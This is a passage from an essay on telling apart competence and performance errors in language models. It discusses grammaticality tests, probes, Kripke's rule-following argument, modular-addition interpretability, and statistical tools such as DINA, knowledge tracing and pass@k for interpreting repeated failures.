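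Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the same material. They wrote a partner for each sentence to make minimal pairs, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models got all or nearly all of the pairs right, except for centre-embedded sentences, on which people were only 47.1 percent accurate. The more probable a sentence was compared with its partner, the more likely people were to accept it.

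They also questioned some of the answers that Dentella and colleagues had counted as correct. For example, Dentella and colleagues counted "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, but many English speakers use it that way. In that part of the test, people split into one group that followed the answer key and another that accepted everything. And 43 percent of people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as wrong. If these people speak a slightly different English, their answers were not mistakes.

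The instructions had also differed. People had to press one of two keys, while the models could reply in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the same instructions as people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but the oldest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then agreed with the answer key more often than people did. The two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, still performed close to chance.

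The older models are the best evidence that asking a model questions can fail to reveal what it knows, because they did very well when tested by the probabilities they assigned and badly when asked about the same kinds of sentence. The reply does not address the unstable answers. An answer that changes from one run to the next suggests that the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. That is a weakness in answering the question and may have little to do with how well the model knows the grammar.

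Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that the new test was unfair to people, who can judge a sentence without seeing the other sentence in the pair. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, a probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They are right that the two tests measure different things. A model used to proofread a letter has to find a mistake in a single sentence, and good results on minimal pairs don't show that it can.

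### Nested sentences, with and without practice

A comparison between people and models can also mislead if only one of them gets to practise. In "The dogs that the farmer near the fences feeds bark", the reader has to match "dogs" with "bark" and "farmer" with "feeds", and ignore "fences". Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested agreement of this kind better than language models did.

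Andrew Lampinen challenged this in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023). As Millière and Rathkopf explain, the people in the earlier experiment had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the test sentences with no introduction. Lampinen put a few worked examples before each test sentence, and the models then did as well as people or better, including on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

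The examples more likely showed the models what kind of text to expect than taught them the rule, because a handful of sentences is very little to learn English agreement from, and the models also succeeded at depths that nobody had tested in people. The people had practised too. Lampinen looked again at their results and found that they may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start, so an evaluator who had tested only their first attempts might have concluded that they lacked the rule.

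### Does probability measure grammar or just frequency?

Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical even though nobody would expect to hear it. A sentence can be improbable because it breaks a rule, but also because it is long, uses rare words or describes something strange. Critics of the probability method therefore argue that it cannot measure knowledge of grammar.

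Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, try to work out when it can. In their model of how people produce text, a writer first picks a message m and then usually expresses it correctly, but makes an error with a small probability ε. The probability of the correct sentence s is then roughly the probability of its message:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

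An ungrammatical sentence s′ mostly comes from people who meant the same thing and made one error:

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here A adjusts for how many different errors the writer could have made and for how common similar messages are. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m), so the difference depends on the error and no longer on how common the message is. The comparison therefore works as long as both sentences express the same message.

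Their example of a bad comparison is "Cordelia went to the store herself" against "He went to the store herself". If people write about an unnamed "he" 10,000 times as often as about a Cordelia, and the grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less likely, then the ungrammatical sentence is still ten times as probable as the grammatical one. A model that gives it the higher probability has made no mistake about grammar. The evaluator should have compared the ungrammatical sentence with "He went to the store himself", which would be 1,000 times as probable.

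For the same reason, no fixed probability threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and longer sentences tend to be less probable. Any ungrammatical sentence with a nonzero probability is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80 percent of matched pairs of English sentences. They then pooled the sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The figure never rose above 75 percent, even when they adjusted the probabilities for sentence length or word frequency. They describe this as poor separation, as their theory predicts. But 75 percent is not far below 80, so for the best of these adjusted scores, matching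 the sentences may help less than the theory suggests.

The theory also assumes that writers are about equally likely to make errors whatever they are trying to say. Hu and colleagues note that heavily centre-embedded sentences may be an exception, and agreement is probably another. After "the key to the cabinets", a model that perfectly imitated Bock and Miller's students would make agreement errors as often as they did, giving "were" about a quarter of the combined probability of "was" and "were". It would still pass the minimal pair, but by a much smaller margin than after "the key to the cabinet". A small difference in probability can therefore mean that the model has learned both the rule and how often people break it.

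### When a model prefers the wrong sentence

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP during training. On 24 of the 67 sets, the model assigned lower average surprisal to the ungrammatical sentences than to the grammatical ones, both early and late in training. They suggest that the model learned the wrong pattern early and kept it.

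Some of these failures probably come from the test. In several sets, the good and bad sentences use different verbs, so they also differ in meaning. In another, the supposedly good sentences are very odd, and many of the bad ones are fine if read differently. Hu and colleagues warn about badly matched pairs like these. The averages can also mislead, because a few extremely surprising sentences can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

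Other failures look more like a real problem with the model. In one set, a noun inside a relative clause comes between the subject and its verb, and the model prefers the verb that fits the nearer noun. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model relies on pairs of words that often appear next to each other. That would be a partial rule, since the subject is usually right beside its verb. But Bock and Miller found that people are also drawn to the nearer noun, so preferring the wrong verb doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the rule. It would help to know whether the model still gets the verb right when the nearer noun is singular and the subject is plural, as the students usually did.

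### Looking for grammar inside a model

Another way to avoid the problems with probability is to look at a model's internal state. A model represents each token in a sentence as a long list of numbers. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for signs of grammaticality in the lists that 25 models produced at the end of each sentence.

They averaged the lists for a set of grammatical sentences and for a set of ungrammatical ones, then subtracted the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one. The result, θ, is a direction that points from ungrammatical to grammatical. To classify a new sentence with list x, they multiplied the matching numbers in θ and x, added up the results, and counted the sentence as grammatical if the total was above zero. Researchers call this kind of classifier a probe.

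Li and Kim built one probe for each model from sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on all 67 BLiMP sets. They counted a set as a success if the probe beat one built with randomly shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The smallest model's probe succeeded on 13.4 percent of the sets, and the best model's probe on 94 percent.

They then checked whether the probes were only detecting improbable sentences. They built new probes from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical sentences, so that a probe relying on probability would give the wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Making the test sentences implausible lowered it by only about 1 point on average. The probes also found no difference between the sentences in a pair at the word just before the error, where both are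 still grammatical.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained on 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged copies of them, made for example by deleting up to five tokens. The probe's successes are good evidence that the models' internal states contain information about grammar separate from probability. But a successful probe could still give many wrong answers. In the five models with the strongest signal, successful English probes were right about two-thirds of the time on average, where guessing would give half. Li and Kim deliberately chose a crude method, and a more complex probe might do better.

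A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Li and Kim say that they have not established how a model comes to place a sentence on one side of the line or the other. One test would be to change the internal state along θ and see whether the model's choice of verb changes. In larger models, the probes sometimes picked the better sentence of a pair more often than the models' own probabilities did, by up to 7 percentage points. If that holds up, some of what these models represent about grammar does not affect which sentence they assign a higher probability, and a test based on probability would miss it.

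### Models that accept bad sentences

Recent chatbots can still be poor at judging single sentences. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. For each of 30 languages, professional linguists wrote sentences designed to fool a model, and the researchers kept 50 with an error and 50 without. They asked each model to answer yes or no to whether each sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

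The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. On a balanced test, that means judging about two-thirds of the sentences correctly. Many models were close to chance, including some that translated well. Their mistakes were mostly accepting sentences that had errors.

Dentella and colleagues had also found that models accept too many sentences as correct. A bias toward the word "yes" can't explain both results, because a model accepts a sentence by answering "yes" in their test but "no" in *M-GATE*. The linguists noticed the same tendency while writing *M-GATE*, since in most languages they found it harder to write correct sentences that a model would reject than incorrect ones that it would accept.

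The scores are weak evidence of how often models miss errors in ordinary text, because a sentence could enter the test only if at least two of five models misjudged it, and Burkert and colleagues then kept the hardest ones. People would do badly on a test of English made up of sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have".

The answer key also follows official rules, and the researchers encouraged the linguists to use mistakes that native speakers often make. One of their examples is the Finnish for "to Thailand", which is officially "Thaimaahan". Three of the five models accepted "Thaimaaseen". If many Finns write it that way, a model that accepts it may have correctly learned how they use the language, though by the official standard that would be a knowledge error. Or the model may know the official form and have failed to notice the wrong one.

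Burkert and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering consistently improved their translations, but helped less with finding errors and made some models worse at it. A person who rereads a centre-embedded sentence with a pencil usually benefits more from the second look.

Comparing the probabilities of "Thaimaahan" and "Thaimaaseen" in the same sentence would help show which explanation is right, but companies often don't let outsiders see these probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Without the probabilities, an evaluator could ask the model to translate "We were supposed to go to Thailand" into Finnish a hundred times and count how often it writes each form. If it writes "Thaimaahan" nearly every time, it probably knows the official form and missed the mistake when asked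 to judge.

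## Does the distinction between knowledge and performance apply to language models?

An evaluator who calls a wrong answer a slip assumes that the model has the right rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that nothing a person has done can justify the same assumption about them, even when they are only adding small numbers. Kripke presented the argument as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. If the argument is right, it applies to language models at least as much as to people.

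### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and Jones answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because Jones has always used the word "plus" for a function that Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the dispute is about which function Jones meant by "plus". The two functions give the same result when both numbers are below 57, so all of Jones's earlier sums fit both.

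Kripke calls the sceptic's idea "absolutely wild", but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and that fact is hard to find. Jones might say that adding means counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the result. The sceptic can reply that Jones always meant "quount" by "count", and that quounting matches counting only for small heaps. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule Jones offers to explain "count" in the same way.

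Jones's answer of 125 is correct if Jones means plus, but a slip if Jones means quus. An evaluator can still mark a model's sums right or wrong by the test's standard. But marking an answer as a slip requires knowing which rule the model has, and the same record of answers fits many rules.

### What if people are disposed to make mistakes?

A natural reply is that Jones means plus because of how Jones would answer new questions. Jones was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers who explain meaning this way are called dispositionalists.

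But people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that Smith is adding badly. But if Smith means by "+" whatever function matches Smith's dispositions, then 28 is the right answer, and nobody could ever be disposed to get a sum wrong.

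Dispositionalists could count only the answers that Smith would give in good conditions, when rested, sober and paying attention. This excludes errors caused by tiredness, but Smith forgets to carry even after a good night's sleep. They could add that conditions are good only when Smith remembers to carry. But forgetting to carry is a mistake only if Smith means plus, which is what they set out to explain.

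Kripke has two further objections. The first is that some numbers are so long that Jones would die before reading them. Jones therefore has no disposition to add them, and a version of quus that differs from plus only on those numbers fits all of Jones's dispositions. The second is that a disposition is a fact about what Jones will say, but the fact that Jones means plus determines what Jones ought to say.

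The double-nines model, which drops a carry at the second of two columns that add to 9, raises much the same problem as Smith. Its answers are consistent both with adding incorrectly and with computing some other function correctly. Kripke points out that we tell a machine's malfunctions from its normal operation by asking what its designers built it to do. That would settle the matter for a pocket calculator, but not for a language model, because nobody designed the way it adds.

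### How philosophers have replied

Simon Blackburn answers the objection about very long numbers by extending the comparison with the glass. A glass now on Earth would break if it were taken to Alpha Centauri and struck, even though it would decay before it got there. In the same way, Jones would give the sum of two enormous numbers by repeating familiar steps enough times. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass wouldn't have to change first in order to break on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add the numbers. With a brain like that, Jones could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that Jones has the potential to be world champion.

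The exchange matters for Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence as what a system can compute under ideal conditions. Those conditions can't include turning the system into a different one. Giving a model more room to write doesn't change its parameters, so it seems a fair allowance. Retraining it for a month does change them, which is closer to giving Jones a new brain.

Jared Warren tries to account for errors by defining normal conditions without mentioning meaning. On his account, Jones means plus if, when clear-headed, Jones gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as Jones answers more questions. Smith fails this test because Smith keeps forgetting to carry. But anyone who makes mistakes at a steady rate also fails it, including a careful accountant who gets one sum in a hundred wrong throughout a career,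 whose ratio settles at about 0.01. A more basic objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone who meant a quus-like function and kept getting it wrong could also give the sum nearly every time.

David Lewis thought plus was a better interpretation of what Jones is doing than quus because adding is more natural. Quus treats some numbers differently from others for no reason, and nothing about Jones suggests an intention to do that. Evaluators reason similarly when they assume that a model that gets 97 out of 100 sums right is using the ordinary method. That is a reasonable first guess about a person but a less safe one about a network, which may use a method people wouldn't consider natural. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, for example, seem to add by looking ahead exactly one column.

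Other philosophers reply that meaning "plus" is a basic fact about Jones, and that Kripke was wrong to ask for an explanation in other terms. Kripke calls this reply "desperate" because it leaves the fact a mystery.

In his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up the search for such a fact and considers when other people are entitled to say that Jones means plus. They are entitled to if Jones usually agrees with them, especially on easy sums, and if Jones's wrong answers look like the products of a familiar procedure. Someone who says that 68 + 57 is 115 has probably forgotten to carry, while someone who says it is 5 is doing something else. Teachers mark homework in much this way, but the approach works less well for language models, which may add by methods that no person uses, so that an ordinary slip looks bizarre to us.

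Kripke's argument also threatens the idea of competence, and Chomsky answered it in *Knowledge of Language* (1986). He replied that a theory about someone's rules goes beyond the evidence in the way any scientific theory does, and that more evidence can count for or against it. This doesn't refute the sceptic, but it is the most useful reply for an evaluator. Each rival to plus predicts particular answers, so an evaluator can test for Kripke's version of quus by asking for 68 + 57, and for the double-nines rule by asking for 2,347 + 1,655. No set of tests can rule out every rival, but an evaluator can rule out the ones that would matter to somebody using the model.

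### Does a network have a grammar apart from its processing?

Some linguists think the distinction fails for language models in particular. People who can't follow "The dog the cat the child owned scratched barked" can work it out with a pencil, which suggests that they have a grammar and a separate, limited memory for applying it. A language model doesn't seem to have this division. It passes every sentence through the same series of calculations, and what it has learned about grammar is spread across its parameters. If the network doesn't store grammar separately from the process that applies it, the claim that a model knew a rule but misapplied it may not describe anything.

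Katzir (2023) rejects the comparison with people in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, and made a similar case with Danny Fox in 2024. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) list the distinction between grammar and behaviour among the facts about human language that don't fit neural networks built without linguistic theory. They note that such networks depend on actual language behaviour by design.

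These linguists mainly argue that language models are bad theories of the human mind. Even if they are right, a model could still fail at something it can do. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, discusses a related argument by the philosopher Gabe Dupre. If people's speech is a poor guide to their grammar, a network trained to imitate that speech probably won't reveal the grammar. This is a good reason for linguists to be careful about using models as evidence, but an evaluator can't use it to explain why a particular model got a sum wrong.

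The lack of a separate grammar also matters less than it might seem. If a model with the same parameters answers correctly under some conditions and incorrectly under others, and the conditions differ only in ways unrelated to the rule, then the wrong answers are poor evidence that the model lacks the rule. This holds even if we don't know where in the network the rule is.

Millière is more cautious. People often fail for temporary reasons that an experimenter can remove, and he doubts that a model's failure on a badly designed test is quite the same. He sees a closer parallel when a network represents something correctly but doesn't use it, or when several of its mechanisms compete to determine the output.

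### Three ways to fail at something one can do

The psychologist Chaz Firestone made an influential case for applying the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that we should put people and machines under similar limits before deciding that one has an ability the other lacks. For example, image-recognition systems confidently label some meaningless-looking patterns as everyday objects, and people don't. This apparent difference in how they see could come from the task, because the systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say that a picture looks like nothing at all. When experimenters made people choose between the machine's label and another one, people tended to pick the machine's.

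Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of factor that can make a language model fail despite its competence. They call these factors auxiliary because they aren't part of that competence. The most familiar are the auxiliary demands of the test, such as having to answer questions about grammar.

A model can also fail because it isn't allowed enough computation. Mathematicians have shown that a model with the usual design can't solve many problems that take a long series of steps if it has to answer immediately. If it writes out its working, it gets another round of calculation for each token it writes. This weakens the claim that models have nothing like a person's pencil and paper.

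The experimental model Huginn-0125 can go from a wrong answer to a right one without writing out its reasoning or changing its parameters. Before producing each word, it repeats a set of internal calculations as many times as the user chooses. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks into jars, and needs larger jars because something was too big. The model has to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it ranks "jars" highest, which is wrong, but after more it ranks "glow sticks" highest. One sentence can't show how often this happens, but Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who built the model, found that its scores on reasoning tests also rose with more repetitions.

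The third kind of factor is interference, in which one mechanism inside the network disrupts another. The best example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on the answers to 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After much more training on the same questions, it got the others right too.

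Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method that the network had learned. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score made up of a few terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

each with a different whole number k. A cosine is at its highest, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Every term reaches that maximum when c is the correct answer, so the correct answer gets the highest score. No schoolchild adds like this, but the method works for numbers the network has never seen together.

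The general method began to form well before the network did well on new questions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the frequencies that the general method uses, the reduced network started to improve earlier than the complete network did. The memorised answers were interfering with the general method, and performance on new questions jumped when further training removed them. For part of its training, then, the network had much of a correct method for adding but still gave wrong answers. Some of the early failures probably occurred because the method was unfinished.

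That was a tiny network with a single task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that even fully trained networks can run more than one algorithm for modular addition at once. Similarly, a language model could have both a general rule for subject-verb agreement and a tendency to match the verb to the nearest noun. Nobody can tell whether it has both from its answers alone.

### When does the cause of a failure lie outside the ability?

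Almost any cause of failure could count as an auxiliary factor without a test for which causes are separate from the competence. Millière and Rathkopf propose a causal test. A failure counts against the competence if it comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes, and is auxiliary if it comes from other parts.

The criterion works well on the modular-addition network. Memorised answers play no role in the cosine method, so a failure they cause is auxiliary. The criterion also gives the right result for the double-nines model. The carrying mechanism that produces its correct answers also drops the carry at the second nine, so that failure is not auxiliary.

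This criterion is harder to accept for a model that slips on 2 percent of close carries. If the network scores the correct digit highest and the software samples another, the cause lies outside the network. But if the network itself sometimes misjudges whether a column adds to 9 or 10, the criterion counts the failure against its competence, because that judgement is part of how it carries correctly the other 98 percent of the time. A person who made the same errors, though, would be making slips. Bie and colleagues would probably agree with the criterion, since they took such errors to show that models have no reliable way of adding. Either way, a slip need not have an auxiliary cause, because a noisy mechanism can produce slips itself.

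Applying the criterion usually means looking inside the model. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) did this for two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, using 14 tasks about how words are related. In one task, the model fills the gap in "A laser is a ____ which creates coherent light". A competent model should rely on what kind of thing a laser is, not on, say, what it is part of. Davies and colleagues trained a probe to detect each relation in the model's internal state. They then changed the state just enough to alter the probe's reading and checked whether the model's answer changed. A large effect from the relevant relation counts as evidence of competence, and a large effect from the other 13 counts against it. The method depends on changing one thing without disturbing others, which is hard to guarantee.

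### A model that is right half the time

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define capability in a way that doesn't require examining a model's internals. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it would reliably succeed if it tried. These conditions include the prompt, how the software picks tokens, and how it splits text into tokens.

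A model counts as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has a mind. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking this by changing the question. If the model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that answers 57 because its prompt includes an instruction to always say 57 would fail the check. The evaluator discards answers that weren't attempts and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

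Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 nine-digit sums right. Guessing would almost never produce a correct nine-digit sum, so the model must be doing something useful, even though the same score on a yes-or-no test would be no better than chance. If the other 50 replies were refusals, the evaluator discards them, and the model has succeeded on every attempt. If instead the model answers correctly whenever no carry is needed and drops the carry whenever one is, its wrong answers count as attempts, because they change with the numbers and not with the wording. This model can't add in general, though it can add numbers that don't require carrying.

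The hardest case is a model that has a 50 percent chance of getting any sum right on each attempt. Harding and Sharadin set no figure for "reliably" and say that the threshold depends on the capability, but they allow the evaluator to change how the software picks an answer. If the wrong answers are all different, running each sum ten times and taking the most common answer gives the right one about 99 percent of the time, so on this definition the model can add.

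Suppose an evaluator applies Harding and Sharadin's check for trying by rewording each of the 100 sums once and keeping only the answers that stay the same. About 25 correct answers survive and almost no wrong ones. The check discards the slips as if the model had not been trying, which leaves a nearly perfect score even though the model has an even chance of getting any one sum wrong. Harding and Sharadin warn that a result is less trustworthy when many answers have been discarded, and they offer the check as only one way of applying the definition. An evaluator who uses it should report how many answers it removed.

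### Can a "performance error" excuse anything?

A determined defender of a model could blame every failure on the prompt, the token limit or interference, and never admit that the model lacks an ability. Millière also mentions the opposite bias, in which researchers overlook people's slips but expect models to be almost perfect.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure counts against an ability unless an explanation compatible with having the ability is at least as good as the explanation that the model lacks it. Their example is the difficulty that language models had in counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. If this causes the error, the model should do better when someone types the word with a space between the letters. If it still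 miscounts, either there is another explanation or the model can't count.

One example is a dispute about analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, if A B C changes to A B E, then M N O should change to M N Q, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tried similar problems with a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

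Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled problems require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly. If they are right, a model with help counting should do well, and they reported that GPT-4 did much better on the shuffled problems when it could write and run code. The code can find the letter two places after another one, but the model still has to work out that the last letter moves two places. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the analogy, but it doesn't show that the earlier models could.

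The wrong answers can also help distinguish miscounting from a failure to use the shuffled alphabet. Suppose that alphabet contains the run P D R M Z, and the task is to move the last letter of P D R two places along. The right answer is P D Z. A model that identifies the analogy but miscounts might output P D M. A model that outputs P D T has used the ordinary alphabet instead, which miscounting doesn't explain.

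Whether counting is auxiliary depends partly on how one defines reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions, although they seem to have less trouble with it, especially when they can look back at the alphabet. Someone who wants a model to find patterns in unfamiliar sequences without tools may reasonably count the failure against it.

### Do the same people make all the mistakes?

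Psychologists had a similar argument about whether people are rational. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments like this could never show that people lack the competence to reason well. He held that our standards of good reasoning come from the considered judgements of ordinary people, so ordinary people must have the competence that the standards describe. On this view, any errors they make must be performance errors, caused for example by distraction or a misleading question, so no experiment could count against the claim that they are competent.

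In *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found a way to test whether reasoning errors are random lapses. If they are, someone who gets one task wrong should be no more likely than anyone else to get another wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each do two tasks, and 200 get each task wrong. If the errors are independent lapses, about 40 people should get both wrong. If 100 people do, the correlation between the two kinds of error is 0.375, which random lapses can't easily explain.

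Stanovich and West found modest positive correlations between many of the tasks. People with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, also tended to reason better. These results are strong evidence that the errors were not all random lapses. They are weaker evidence that people lacked the rules because, as Stanovich and West recognised, a lasting tendency in some people to be inattentive would also produce correlations.

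Evaluators can use the idea by asking a model the same 100 sums twice, once as plain numbers and once as shopping bills. If it gets 10 wrong each time through independent slips, only about one sum should be wrong in both versions. If the same 10 are wrong both times, something about those sums is causing the errors. The cause might be a missing rule for carrying or the way the software splits those numbers into tokens.

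## What pattern of violations points to a missing rule?

Asking a model the same questions twice can show whether its errors are random, but an evaluator also needs to know how much weight to give a repeated failure. Educational testers have the same difficulty, because a student who knows the method may slip and one who doesn't may guess correctly.

One of their basic tools is a statistical model called DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, set out how it works. The tester lists the skills that each question requires. If there were no noise, students would get a question right if they had every skill on its list, and wrong if they lacked any of them. The noise comes from a slip rate s and a guess rate g:

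P(correct) = 1 − s, if the student has all the required skills

P(correct) = g, if the student lacks at least one

Each question can have its own s and g, as long as 1 − s is larger than g. Testers who use DINA also assume that slips and guesses are independent, so a slip on one question doesn't make a slip on the next more likely. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) uses the method to infer physics students' skills from their answers to three tests.

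### Nine right out of ten

Suppose a language model answers ten sums, choosing from four options each time, and gets nine right. Assume that a model that can add still gets 5 percent of sums wrong (the slip rate), and that a model that is guessing gets 25 percent right (the guess rate). A model that can add would produce this record with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.03. A model that was guessing would produce it with probability 0.25⁹ × 0.75, or about 0.000003. The record is therefore about 11,000 times more likely if the model can add than if it is guessing.

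Few evaluators would have suspected guessing, though. A more plausible alternative is that the model has a partial rule that gives the right answer to 90 percent of such sums. That rule would produce the same record with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04. The ratio of knowing the rule to having the partial one is then about 0.8 to 1, so we can't tell from the score which the model has.

Testing more sums of the same kind distinguishes the two explanations only slowly. If the model can add but slips on 5 percent of sums, it would typically take about 180 sums for the results to favour that explanation by 20 to 1. If it slipped on 10 percent, no number of sums would be enough, because both explanations would predict the same score.

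Rerunning the sum that the model got wrong is much more informative. A model that can add will slip on it again only 5 percent of the time, while a model that applies the partial rule deterministically will fail every time. A second failure therefore favours the partial rule by 20 to 1, and a success rules it out. The rerun needs a new random draw, since a model at temperature zero can repeat the same slip every time.

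The evaluator also has to consider how plausible each explanation was to begin with. If someone gave this partial rule only a 1 percent chance of being right, the odds would still be about 4 to 1 against it after the second failure. A third failure would shift them to about 5 to 1 in its favour.

Which wrong answer the model gives also matters. If a slip is equally likely to produce any of the three wrong options, a second failure with the same wrong option favours the partial rule by 60 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. But slips also produce some wrong answers more often than others. A model that omits a carry will usually be wrong by one in the same column, whether the cause is a slip or a partial rule.

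All these figures depend on the slip rate. If it were 20 percent, a second failure would favour the partial rule by only 5 to 1. An evaluator could estimate the slip rate by repeatedly giving the model sums it usually gets right, but those sums may be easier than the one it failed.

### When the student is still learning

Students learn during a test or a course, so a tutor has to judge whether a mistake came before or after the student learned the rule. Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in 1995 for software that taught programming. The method estimates the probability that a student knows a rule and updates the estimate after each answer.

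The method has four parameters, as van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explains: the slip rate s, the guess rate g, the probability that the student knew the rule at the start, and the probability t of learning it at each step. If the current estimate is L, then after a correct answer it becomes

L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

and after a wrong answer

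L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)].

The tutor then adds t(1 − L′), in case the student has just learned the rule.

In one of van de Sande's examples, s is 0.05, g is 0.3, t is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0.36. A correct first answer raises it to 0.68, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.13. Further wrong answers never bring the estimate below about 0.11, because the student has another chance to learn after each one. If s and g added up to more than 1, a correct answer would count as evidence that the student didn't know the rule.

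A language model's parameters don't change between separate prompts, so an evaluator who starts a new conversation for each question can set t to zero. The updates then give the same result as the calculation for the ten sums. If all the questions come in one conversation, especially with feedback, the model may do better on later ones because its input includes the earlier ones.

### At least once, or every time

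Evaluators of language models usually summarise repeated runs with two measures that have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Three models with 90 percent accuracy can have very different results over five attempts:

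| How the model fails | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on 10 percent of attempts at every question | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| Always fails the same 10 percent of questions | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always fails 5 percent of questions and slips on about 5 percent of attempts at the rest | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

A model that has learned only part of a rule can therefore score higher on pass^5 than one that slips at random, and lower on pass@5. Some evaluators divide pass^k by ordinary accuracy to measure consistency, as in *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in Southeast Asian languages. The model that always fails the same questions scores a perfect 1 on this ratio because it always passes the others.

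Pass@k is a poor sign of knowledge when questions are easy to guess. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 76 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 94 percent chance in ten. One success on a nine-digit sum is much better evidence of knowledge, because a lucky guess is almost impossible.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer service agents that have to follow a company's rules. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, completed less than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 percent. For an airline that wants an agent to follow its refund policy with every customer, pass^k is the more useful measure, whatever the cause of the failures.

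### Easy questions, asked six times

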